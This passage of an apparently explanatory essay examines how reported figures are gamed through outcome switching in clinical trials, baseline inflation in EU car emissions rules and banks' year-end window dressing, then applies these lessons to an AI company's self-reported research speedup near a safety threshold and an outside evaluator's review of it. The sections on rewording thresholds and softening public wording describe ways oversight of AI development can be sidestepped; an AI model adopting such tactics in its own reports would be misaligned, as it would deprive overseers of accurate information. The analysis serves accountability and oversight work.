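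A reader who knows that the researchers tested ten outcomes can correct for it by requiring a *p*-value below 0.5% for each, which brings the overall chance of a false positive back to 4.9%. If the paper reports only the one outcome that worked, readers have no reason to make this correction, so an undeclared change does much more damage than a declared one.

### COMPare's six weeks in five journals

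The COMPare project at the University of Oxford, led by Ben Goldacre, checked every trial that five leading journals published between October 19 and November 30, 2015. All five were listed as endorsing the CONSORT trial-reporting guidelines. For each trial, the team looked for a protocol (the full plan) dated before the trial began, or a registry entry if it found no such protocol, and then searched the article and its appendices for each outcome. This took between one and seven hours per trial. When the team found a discrepancy that the article did not declare, it sent the journal a letter for publication.

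Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, in *COMPare*, report that 58 of the 67 trials (87%) needed a letter.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 6.4 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 8.3 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 4.1 | 11 | 0 |
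| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 8.0 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 27 of 28 | 2.9 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 67 | 74 of 97 | 5.4 | 58 | 23 |

The articles entirely omitted 19 of the 97 planned primary outcomes and 367 of the 818 secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without identifying them as new. *The Lancet* gave readers two weeks to submit a letter and took an average of 150 days to print one. The *BMJ* and *Annals* posted letters online immediately.

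The 87% includes minor omissions, because COMPare sent a letter even if a trial had left out only one secondary outcome. Thirteen trials (19%) left out a primary outcome, which is more serious. COMPare made no claim about motives and did not measure whether the switches made treatments look better.

### What editors and researchers said in reply

The *New England Journal* had the best record on primary outcomes and rejected every letter. In emails that Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues published, deputy editor Dan Longo wrote that the journal had no room for all secondary outcomes, and that any interested reader could compare the article with the plan. Lack of room is a weak explanation, because the journal's articles added about three unplanned outcomes each and online appendices have no page limit. Readers can check, but few will spend several hours on one article.

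COMPare counted an outcome as correctly reported whenever the article declared the change. Two objections overlook this. The editors of *Annals* argued that plans can be mistaken and that prespecification "is not an altar at which to worship". An experienced trial researcher, commenting on Retraction Watch's *Top journals give mixed response to learning published trials didn't proceed* (2016), asked whether Alexander Fleming should have kept quiet about penicillin because he had not planned to find it. Under COMPare's rule, Fleming would only have had to say that the finding was unexpected.

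The PATHWAY-2 researchers, who tested drugs for resistant high blood pressure, replied that they had published a detailed analysis plan before they finalised the data or learned which patients had received which drug. COMPare answered that CONSORT counts changes from the start of the trial. COMPare read the guidelines correctly, but its answer does not fully meet the objection. Some of the discrepancies it counted were changes made before anyone had seen results, so those outcomes cannot have been chosen to suit the results. The researchers' case was still weaker than it sounds, because they had registered different sets of outcomes in February and July 2015, neither of which matched their protocol of that June, and a reader could not have known which set was the real plan.

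Researchers also complained that COMPare counted each time point as a separate outcome. The team found 21 undeclared outcomes in one *BMJ* trial, which had reported symptoms of depression and anxiety at the start and at six later dates. That trial apparently supplied most of the 25 undeclared outcomes in the *BMJ*'s row of the table. Time points can matter a great deal, because a drug may look better at one time than another. The article on a hepatitis C trial called ASTRAL-1, for example, gave the response to treatment at different times from those in the registry. But researchers who report every date they took a measurement have hidden nothing, so the complaint is a fair criticism of COMPare's totals.

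Factual challenges to the coding mostly failed. The *New England Journal* gave journalists a list of six supposed errors in COMPare's assessment of ASTRAL-1. Goldacre and colleagues rejected all six. In one, the editors had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended. The team admitted two mistakes among 756 discrepancies, both found through feedback on the data it had posted online. The team was ruling on challenges to its own work, but others could use the posted data to check its assessments.

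A dispute over a trial in *Annals* shows how much freedom a vague plan leaves researchers. The registry listed one primary outcome as "glycaemic control", without saying how the researchers would measure it. Goldacre (2016), in *Where does Annals of Internal Medicine stand on outcome switching?*, assumed that this meant HbA1c, the usual blood test for average sugar levels over recent months. The article listed HbA1c, which did not change significantly, as a secondary outcome. Its primary outcomes were fasting glucose and an index of insulin resistance, which both changed significantly. The editors replied that the authors had defined glycaemic control differently. HbA1c is the more natural reading, but the registry entry did not rule out the other measures. Like a LIBOR submitter with a range of honest answers, the authors could choose a favourable one without saying anything false.

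Many researchers asked readers to trust them, saying either that they had no motive to mislead or that the main result would have been the same. In a companion paper, also called *COMPare* (2019), Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues analysed replies from 20 research teams. Only eight teams clearly acknowledged a discrepancy, and only one of the 58 trials received a formal correction, in the *BMJ*. However, Lewis reported in *Journal to Publish Clinical Trial Protocols* that *Annals* had begun requiring authors to publish their protocols, although the *Annals* editors said they had planned this before COMPare's letters.

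### Which way the switches point

COMPare's results are in line with earlier work. A 2015 review by Jones, Keil and colleagues, which Goldacre and colleagues summarise, covered 27 studies that compared planned and published outcomes. In the median study, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. In the eight studies that also examined the effect on significance, switching favoured significant results in half the trials. The reviewers thought this was probably an underestimate, since they often could not see the results for the dropped outcomes.

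Comparing an article with the registry can also miss changes, because researchers can edit their entries at any time. The registry keeps the old versions but displays the latest one. Among 1,746 randomised trials that German university hospitals completed between 2009 and 2017, 23% had some change to the registered primary outcome after the trial started, and 8% had one added, dropped, promoted or demoted. In a random sample of 292 of these trials, 14% had changes that appeared only in the entry's history, because the latest version matched the article. Of the 161 trials in the sample with any change, only two had it reported in the article. Most of the changes were minor, such as added detail, and some were surely improvements. Even so, a dated plan is of little use if the firm can edit it and readers see only the current text.

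The clearest evidence on whether outcome switches favour significant results comes from cohort studies, which compare treated and untreated people without assigning them at random. In *Outcome switching in cohort studies of interventions*, published in the *BMJ*, Song, Jespersen and colleagues screened 9,965 registry entries and found 124 studies that had registered within a month of starting and later published results. Sixty of them (48%) switched a primary outcome, and two of those explained why. Of 57 studies that promoted, demoted or introduced an outcome, 44 (77%) favoured significant results, either by making a significant outcome primary or by removing primary status from a non-significant one. Carelessness should produce errors in both directions, so this imbalance suggests that the results influenced many of the choices.

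### When a regulator already has the plan

A drug company that wants approval in the United States has to register its trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in advance and later submit the results. The agency's reviewers then analyse each trial according to its original plan, whatever the company publishes. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared these reviews with the published literature for 74 trials of antidepressants in more than 12,000 patients. *Reporting bias in medical research* gives their results:

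| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published | Published as positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 37 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 14 | 11 |

In the journals, 48 of 51 trials (94%) appeared positive, compared with 38 of 74 (51%) in the FDA's files. The drugs also looked about a third more effective in the journals than in the files.

Most of this gap came from trials that companies did not publish in separate articles, not from switched outcomes. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* shows that many of them had appeared in articles that combined several trials, but those articles seldom reported whether the drug worked better than a placebo in each trial, which was the original question. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* isolates the part due to switching in a larger set of 105 trials. Companies published 25 of the 52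 trials that the FDA considered negative or questionable. Ten of those 25 became positive in print because the authors left out unfavourable outcomes or exchanged primary and secondary ones, which nobody could have discovered from the articles alone.

The FDA's files protected the approval decision from the distortion, because the agency never had to rely on the published version. The files also let researchers measure the distortion later, but they did not prevent it, and for years they did not correct it.

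### Large heart trials before and after 2000

If registration makes switching outcomes harder, positive results should become rarer once it is compulsory. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) tested this in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, using 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none were registered beforehand, and 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. All 25 later trials were registered beforehand, and two (8%) found a significant benefit.

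Twelve of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the primary one. If researchers had been free to call one of these outcomes primary, about half of the later trials could have counted as successes, not far from the old rate.

Kaplan and Irvin consider several of the many other things that changed around 2000. Comparing new drugs with effective older ones instead of a placebo would make benefits harder to find, but the share of trials using a placebo hardly changed (60% before and 64% after). Industry support, which 23 of the 25 later trials had, should have made favorable results more likely. Few promising heart drugs were in development, but nearly all the trials tested treatments that were already approved. They find it harder to dismiss the improvement in ordinary heart care, which leaves less room for a new treatment to help. The institute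 also became more involved in designing its trials.

A change in the type of outcome measured does not explain the drop. About half of the earlier trials on their list had a primary outcome such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, which a drug can change more easily than the number of deaths, while only four of the later ones did. But the drop also appears among the trials that measured deaths, heart attacks, strokes or similar events. On a rough sorting of the list, 7 of the 14 earlier trials of this type were positive, compared with 1 of 21 later ones.

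Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall from 57% to 8%, and they could not show this with 55 trials and a single before-and-after comparison. Registration probably explains part of the fall, but the fall is too large for registration to explain all of it, and large trials often find no benefit anyway. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found a significant benefit on the primary outcome in only 33 of 120 very large trials.

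### Looking for bunching at the 5% line

If researchers nudge their results across the 5% significance threshold, *p*-values should bunch just below it. Unlike speedup figures, trial results are numerous enough to test this. *Examination of CIs in health and medical journals from 1976 to 2019* notes that medical journals do contain an implausible excess of *p*-values just below 5%. But journals prefer significant results, so the excess could come from editors' choices as well as researchers'.

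In *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020) avoided this problem by using results that sponsors had reported directly to ClinicalTrials.gov. They examined more than 7,600 primary results from phase II trials, which test a drug on a fairly small group, and phase III trials, which are larger and whose results usually determine whether a regulator approves the drug. They found no excess of results just past the threshold for statistical significance.

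Adda and colleagues found that 71% of companies' phase III results were significant, compared with 46% in phase II. Some gap is expected, because companies tend to abandon drugs that do badly in phase II. By linking trials of the same drug for the same disease, the researchers estimated how much of the gap this selection explained. For the ten largest companies, it explained all but 3.4 of 21.9 percentage points, and the remainder could be due to chance. For smaller companies, part of a 25.8-point gap remained unexplained. The frequency of their phase III results also jumped at the 5% significance threshold and stayed higher beyond it, which suggests that some companies withheld results that fell short. Smaller firms may depend more on a single drug and have less reputation to lose, which means a larger *G* and a smaller *F* in the condition for shading.

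Decker and Ottaviani later divided 4,810 trials by whether the sponsor had registered them before they began. Among trials registered late, results were 54% more frequent just past the significance threshold than just short of it, while there was no significant jump among those registered on time. The difference remained when they compared trials by the same sponsor, so it can't be explained only by some sponsors being more careful than others. However, only 9.5% of eligible trials had reported an exact *p*-value, and the rest may well be worse.

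A smooth distribution of *p*-values is also weaker evidence against outcome switching than it appears. Bunching tests detect behaviour that changes at the 5% threshold, such as hiding a result because its *p*-value is 6%. Researchers who always report the best of ten outcomes will get too many significant results, but their reported *p*-values will be spread smoothly across the threshold. The results of Adda and colleagues are therefore good evidence against widespread nudging in registered results, but weaker evidence about how researchers chose their outcomes, which readers can check only against the original plan.

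A plan for a speedup figure would need the four details that Song and colleagues looked for in each primary outcome. Only 24% of their studies had fully specified them. The company would have to state what it measures (progress speedup or labour uplift, and on which benchmarks), how it expresses the change (for instance, as a ratio of two growth rates), how it combines many scores into one number, and which dates it covers, including the reference year. The plan would also need rules for outliers and unreleased models, and it would have to name one estimate as primary, because otherwise a company with ten estimates could pick whichever suits it. An outside body should hold a dated copy of the plan and of the threshold's exact wording, which Anthropic clarified in 2026. The company could later switch to a better method if it disclosed the change and also published the figure from the old method.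 The plan would still be weaker than a trial's, because researchers in a blinded trial write their plan without knowing the results, whereas an AI company sees its own benchmark scores every week. A plan written in June for a report in August would resemble a trial registered late, so the company would do better to set its method for models it has not yet trained.

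## How carmakers and banks picked the baseline and the date

A dated plan stops a firm from quietly changing what it measures. But if the reported figure is a multiple or a percentage change, the firm can still skew it by changing the baseline or the timing of the measurement.

Baseline inflation means raising the starting value from which a later change will be measured. A dieter who drinks two litres of water before the first weigh-in will seem to lose two extra kilograms. Window dressing means making a figure look better on the reporting date than it does at other times, as when the dieter fasts the day before the final weigh-in. In both cases the dieter still reports body weight, and the scales may be accurate, whereas outcome switching would mean reporting waist size instead. A reader who checks only that a firm reported the promised outcome will therefore miss both practices.

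### Car targets that depended on a future year

The EU limits the average CO2 emissions of each carmaker's new cars. Under *Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2019), a carmaker pays €95 per car for every gram per kilometre that its average is over its target. Until 2020, compliance depended on a laboratory test from the 1970s called the NEDC. *2025 and 2030 CO2 emission targets for Light Duty Vehicles* (Suarez, Komnos and colleagues, 2023), a report by the European Commission's research centre, puts the gap between official and on-road emissions at almost 40% by 2017. That year the EU began to introduce a more realistic test, the WLTP, which generally gives higher values for the same car.

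The EU then had to translate its target of 95 g/km into the terms of the new test. During the changeover each new car had a value under both tests, and the EU planned to use each carmaker's averages for 2020:

new-test target for 2021 = old-test target × (declared new-test average / old-test average)

A carmaker whose target and average were both 95 g/km on the old test, and whose cars emit 110 on the new one, would get a new target of 110. If it declared 115 for the same cars, its target would be 115. In 2017 the Commission had also proposed cutting emissions by a further 15% by 2025 and 30% by 2030, both counted from the 2021 level, so the higher declaration would raise those targets too. It would not count against the carmaker in 2020, because the old test still decided compliance that year. Oeko-Institut's *CO2 emission standards for cars and vans* calls this a "huge incentive" that the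 Commission had created unintentionally. The German research institute had already discussed the problem in an October 2017 paper.

### The Commission's finding in 2018

Before selling a model, a carmaker has it tested under an authority's supervision and then declares an official emissions value. Under the old test, the declared value was typically about 4% below the measured one, according to BVRLA's *Carmakers accused of inflating WLTP emissions levels*. In July 2018 the Commission reported that under the new test, declared values in 114 sets of data were on average 4.5% above the measured ones, and 13% above for some models. The new rules forbade carmakers to declare less than they had measured but set no upper limit.

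The Commission also had some evidence that carmakers were raising the measured values themselves. Transport & Environment's *Ending the cheating and collusion* (2018), a paper by a campaign group, lists the settings the Commission described. Cars started the new test with a depleted battery, so the engine burned extra fuel to charge it. The system that switches off the engine when the car stops was inactive. The driver changed gear at points that kept the engine speed higher. The Commission estimated the effect at about 5%.

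If *i* is the inflation of the baseline and *c* the required cut, a carmaker that stops inflating its values by the target year really has to cut emissions by

1 − (1 + *i*) × (1 − *c*)

| Inflation of the baseline | Real cut when the rule requires 15% | Real cut when the rule requires 30% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 30% |
| 4.5% (declared values only) | 11.2% | 26.9% |
| 10% (test settings as well) | 6.5% | 23% |

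The bottom row matches the calculation in Transport & Environment's *Documents reveal*. Inflating the baseline by 10% removes more than half of a 15% cut but less than a quarter of a 30% cut, so the baseline matters most when the required change is small.

### How good the carmakers' defence was

Müller (2018), in *EU carmakers 'inflating' emissions to skew carbon targets*, reported that Volkswagen ruled out any artificial increase in its emissions values and that PSA, the maker of Peugeot and Citroën, said there was no cheating. The industry association ACEA said the problem was not industry-wide. It argued that inflated values would hurt a carmaker, because most EU countries tax cars by their CO2 emissions and buyers compare fuel consumption (Autovista24, *EU Commission wary of inflated CO2 levels in WLTP testing*, 2018).

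Each carmaker's own 2021 target rose with its own declared values, so it could gain from inflating them without any agreement, even though the tax is a real cost. Transport & Environment concluded that the carmakers must have colluded, since a company that inflated its values alone would lose sales because of the tax, but the tax does not prove this.

Part of the gap also had an innocent explanation. If a carmaker ran only one test, the rules required it to declare a value at least 1% above the measured one. *Impact of WLTP introduction on CO2 emissions from M1 and N1 vehicles* (Chatzipanagi, Pavlovic and colleagues, 2020) found that nearly all the models in its sample had been tested only once, so about 1 of the 4.5 percentage points was probably compulsory. Carmakers also leave a margin because authorities later check cars from the production line, and a car that emits more than its declared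 value can fail.

A carmaker gains nothing from a constant margin, because if it always declares 5% too much, its later results are 5% too high as well. It benefits only if it drops the margin after the EU has set the baseline. A fall in the margin after 2020 would therefore be better evidence of gaming than the margin itself. The test settings are harder to defend, because a carmaker has little innocent reason to switch off a fuel-saving system for one test and leave it on for the other. But the Commission named no companies and had less evidence on this point.

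### Measured values instead of declared ones

ACEA said it generally agreed with the European Commission's proposed remedies, and the EU adopted them quickly. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2043* (2018) required carmakers to report the measured value for every new car registered in 2020. Measured values could still be inflated if the test settings made a car burn more fuel, so the regulation also covered those settings. Testers had to correct the results for battery charge, leave fuel-saving technology on in both tests, use the same driving mode, and follow a standard rule for changing gear. Carmakers had to retest models already approved under other conditions, or correct the result if only the battery was at issue. In April 2019 the EU required the baseline for the targets from 2025 to use the measured values.

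Suarez and colleagues later calculated what this prevented. In 2020, declared values for cars that were not fully electric were on average 4.8% above measured ones. Hyundai and Kia averaged less than 2%, while Seat and Ford's German company averaged more than 6%. The measured values gave a baseline of 110.1 g/km and a 2025 target of 93.6 g/km, whereas declared values would have given a target of about 98 g/km. A carmaker just meeting the looser target would have avoided penalties of roughly €430 per car, or €430 million a year on a million cars.

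The fix did not cover 2021 to 2024, when targets still depended on declared values. That may be why the average margin was no smaller in 2020 than the Commission had found in 2018, although carmakers' caution about production checks would also explain it.

### Large banks at the end of the year

The Basel Committee scores the world's largest banks each year on how much damage their failure would do. The score gives equal weight to five categories: size, links to other financial firms, complexity, activity across borders, and how hard the bank's services would be to replace. Each category has one or more indicators, such as the face value of the bank's derivatives that do not trade on an exchange. The bank's score on an indicator depends on its share of the total for all banks in the sample:

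score = sum of (weight × bank's amount / total for all banks) × 10,000

A bank that scores 130 points or more counts as globally systemically important and must hold extra capital worth 1% of its risk-weighted assets. The requirement rises to 1.5% at 230 points and 2% at 330, with further steps above that. Under this system, banks have reported most indicators at their year-end values.

Suppose a bank normally scores 240 and holds 8% of the sample's derivatives, an indicator with a weight of one-fifteenth, so its derivatives contribute 53 points. If the bank cuts them by a quarter for the last days of December, its score falls to about 227, and its extra capital requirement drops from 1.5% to 1%. With risk-weighted assets of $400 billion, that lowers the capital it must hold by $2 billion for a whole year. Unlike a bank that lowballed its LIBOR submission, this bank has reported a true figure,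 but the figure describes only a few days.

Because the score uses shares, one bank's window dressing also affects the others. If every bank cut its derivatives by a quarter, no score would change. If every bank except this one did, its share would rise from 8% to 10.4% and its score by 16 points. A bank that behaves the same way all year can therefore face a higher requirement because of its competitors' window dressing.

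Year-end dips alone do not prove that banks are responding to the scores. Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets* notes that other companies also tidy up their balance sheets at reporting dates to reassure investors. Customers may trade less in late December. In a March 2024 working paper, Naylor, Corrias and Welz used data from one of the Basel Committee's impact studies to separate the effect of the scores from other causes, and concluded that the scoring system does encourage window dressing. FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’* reports the Committee's finding that window dressing accounts for about half of the year-end contraction, with particularly large adjustments in derivatives.

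The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2024) calls window dressing "unacceptable" and warns that it could disrupt financial markets. The Committee proposed that banks report most indicators as averages over the year. The Full FX's *Basel Committee Seeks to Clamp Down on G-SIB “Window Dressing”* reports that the Committee leaned towards daily averages but also asked for views on month-end and quarter-end values. Cutting derivatives by a quarter on ten of 250 working days lowers a daily average by only 1%, but a bank reporting month-end averages could repeat its December cut every month.

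GFMA, IIF and ISDA, which represent banks and derivatives dealers, replied that the proposal did not rest on robust evidence of window dressing. The consultation closed in June 2024, and the Basel Committee said it would publish its conclusion after reviewing the responses and doing further analysis. Averaging would be a reasonable precaution even if the estimate of one half is too high, because it barely reduces accuracy for a bank that does not adjust its year-end positions. However, it requires the bank to collect reliable figures far more often.

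### One rate of progress, two speedups

A progress speedup is a ratio as well. In an invented example, an index of a company's AI capabilities is now rising by 22 points a year. It rose by 10 points a year in one earlier period and by 13 in a later one:

22 / 10 = 2.2

22 / 13 = 1.7

With the same models and the same current data, the company is above a twofold threshold by the first comparison and well below it by the second. An analyst could defend either baseline, because the slower period had less AI assistance, while the faster one may better show what people can achieve with modern methods and hardware.

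Anthropic's policy narrows this choice, because one of its two baselines is the fastest extended progress without significant AI help. That would be the faster period, if AI had not already helped much during it. But if AI supplied 2 of the 13 points, the rate without it was 11, and the speedup is exactly 2. A company that used 13 would include some of AI's contribution in the baseline.

A baseline that moves forward each year can hide even more. If progress becomes 1.5 times as fast every year, a company that always compares with the previous year will report 1.5 each time. After three years, it will be progressing 3.4 times as fast as at the start without ever having reported a doubling.

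The measurement date matters because new models arrive at intervals. Suppose the company finishes a new model every six months and each one adds 11 points, which again makes 22 a year. A 15-month measuring period can contain either two or three new models, depending on when it starts. With a baseline of 10, the company would report 1.8 if the period contained two and 2.6 if it contained three. The company could bring the figure below 2 by ending the period just before a new model arrives, or by holding the model back until after the report. Only holding it back would be window dressing in the banks' sense, but the report would show the same low figure either way.

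### What a rule has to fix, and how long it has to wait

To stop a company from choosing its own baseline, a rule has to give the calendar dates of the baseline period and say how to remove any AI contribution. A past period is safer than a future one because the company can no longer change what it did then. The company could still lobby for a convenient past period, so someone else should choose it. If a better benchmark replaces the old one, the company should run both on the same models under the same conditions and recalculate the baseline, as the EU eventually required of carmakers.

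A rule on the date has to set when each measurement period begins and ends and which models count, including those the company uses only internally. It can also require an average over the period or let an outside body pick measurement dates without notice.

Averaging a figure over past months delays when it shows a change. If a speedup rises steadily from 1.5 to 2.5 over a calendar year, it passes 2 at midyear, but the average over the past 12 months reaches 2 only at the end of the year. With steady growth, the delay is half the averaging period. A six-month delay may be acceptable for a bank's capital requirement, which changes slowly, but an AI company could train another model in that time.

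In June 2025 the European Union allowed carmakers to meet their CO2 targets on average over 2025 to 2027, which delays any penalty until all three years are over. It did this as a concession to the industry, not to prevent window dressing. A carmaker that was 6 g/km over its target in 2025 would previously have owed €570 per car for that year. It can now cancel the excess by finishing 3 g/km under its targets in each of the next two years, if its sales stay the same.

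A three-month average would cut the delay for a speedup figure to about six weeks, but a single new model would then change the result much more. Anthropic's threshold avoids some of the delay by covering expected as well as observed progress, although the company makes the forecast itself.

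## A reported speedup close to its threshold, Anthropic in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic had to choose a baseline and a date for its own speedup when that speedup was close to twofold. In February it argued that the risk from automated research was very low. It then reworded its threshold twice and showed an outside evaluator a private risk report in which it was less sure of its position than in the public one. In November it announced that it had met the threshold.

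### A survey of 16 people

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Its evidence included a survey of 16 staff about their use of the model. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic also relied on internal tests of research ability and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, which it had not published.

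METR concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the argument. It criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 people at random and all of them had agreed on some point, as many as 17% of their colleagues could have disagreed (at 95% confidence). Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". This looks careless, but it presumably made the result more reassuring, and nobody could have found it from the published summary.

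METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the research itself. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own later tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports of the model automating any field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It recommended larger and more detailed surveys, and measures that would give earlier warning.

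### Three versions of the threshold

Anthropic also revised the threshold itself during these months.

| Version (2026) | What has to happen | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0, February 24 | A model could compress two years of progress into one | Progress in 2018–2024 |
| 3.1, April 2 | Anthropic observes or expects a doubled rate of progress, plausibly due in large part to automation, so that the trend "could" lead to more acceleration | The rate it would expect without significant AI help |
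| 3.4, July 8 | The same, but more acceleration now "seems likely" | That rate, and also the fastest extended rate it has seen without significant AI help |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) used a calendar period as its baseline. In an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic had estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year in that period, so two years of progress in one year meant growth of roughly 1,000-fold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) dropped the period and illustrated a doubling with a baseline of ninefold growth a year. The ninefold figure is only an example, but with that baseline, 81-fold growth in a year counts as a doubling, while with a 35-fold baseline it is a speedup of only about 1.2 times (ln 81 / ln 35 = 1.24).

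Anthropic called the April rewording a minor update that did not significantly change the policy's substance. But it made the figure harder to check, because it replaced a period that people could look up with a rate that nobody can observe. It may also have made the threshold easier to cross, if the rate without AI help was below the 2018–2024 average, and a company trying to stay under the threshold would not have wanted that.

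The July changes are more awkward because both make the threshold harder to cross. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), progress has to be double the higher of two baselines to cross it. There is a good technical reason for this, because if progress happened to be slow just before AI began to help, a return to the ordinary pace would look like acceleration. METR later raised the same concern about its own estimate. But the new wording took effect a week before the date that the next risk report covered. If the fastest extended rate was 5% above the other baseline, a company at 1.97 under the July wording would have been at 2.07 under the April wording.

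The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the new wording harder to parse but acceptable. He expects AI companies to change or sidestep a threshold when a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act as if a model had crossed a threshold when it is obviously risky but technically below it. He thinks companies should be able to loosen their rules, but that they should require much stronger reasons than they do now, especially when they are about to cross a threshold.

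### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Kwa recalls that in the model's system card, which describes its abilities and risks, Anthropic said the effect of AI on the company's overall progress was "well short of" twofold.

Anthropic also estimated how fast its benchmark index was growing. If the trend changed with the earlier Opus 4.5, growth had risen from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. If it changed with Opus 4.6, growth had risen from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3. The higher figure depends mostly on a jump between two models released two months apart, so it is weak evidence of a lasting change. Even the 1.9 figure is compatible with an AI speedup "well short of" twofold if people, rather than AI, produced most of the acceleration. METR later judged that factors other than AI probably played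 a large part in late 2025.

Anthropic's next *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes the models the company had on July 15 and includes a section on the updated threshold for automated research. In the public version, as Brinsa recounts, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

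METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, which rounds to 2.0. If such an estimate has a standard error of about a third, as METR's own later estimate did, there is a 46% chance that the true value is above 2. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would lower that chance somewhat. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

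METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed what it called Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The threshold also covers progress that Anthropic expects, whereas "not yet" describes progress so far. One indicator was at 1.97 and stronger models were coming, so a forecast of 2 would have been plausible in August.

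### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR based its review on a larger investigation, which it also published on November 5. From August 12 to October 29, its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, had access to Anthropic's data. The team held about 15 interviews and examined training data, computing budgets, headcount, records of AI use and benchmark scores for unreleased models. It did not request or receive access to the unreleased models themselves.

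Bot Mutiny lists the conditions under which METR worked. METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of the company's models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Partway through, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

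These conditions allow pressure towards a favourable finding, but METR's was not especially favourable. Nor does METR seem to have sought a high number. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. The main evidence they could publish was the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR's estimates from it varied widely:

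| Analysis | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval of the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The confidence interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Changing that assumption produces the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

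METR offered two explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Further progress is also getting harder to measure because the benchmarks are becoming saturated, with the best models already getting most answers right.

METR also used average progress over 19 months as its baseline, whereas Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with the fastest extended progress without significant AI help. METR warned that Anthropic may have been unusually slow before late 2025. If the fastest extended rate was 10% above METR's baseline, the speedup would fall from 1.9 to 1.7. But AI was already helping somewhat during those 19 months, and removing its contribution would lower the baseline and raise the speedup.

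The newest unreleased models made a lasting change in the pace of progress look more likely than a single jump. Mowshowitz notes that someone who saw only the public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Outsiders could not have made METR's case from published data.

The cause of the acceleration was even less certain. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration in October to AI, but called this a subjective guess. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. One researcher told METR that AI had made it practical to try ideas that would once have taken a day or two to implement. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

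Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted evidence included measures of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

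The reason is credible, since a competitor would learn a lot from knowing which research methods gave Anthropic its gains. But METR did not endorse that reason, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. If METR had lacked that right, readers might have taken the benchmark index for the whole case.

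Much of the uncertainty disappeared as the finding spread. The one-line summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning well-specified tasks or a range.

### Staff who felt twelve times faster

In October, Anthropic staff who answered informal emoji polls on Slack said that, on average, the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The respondents were not a random sample, and the polls were about labour uplift, not progress speedup.

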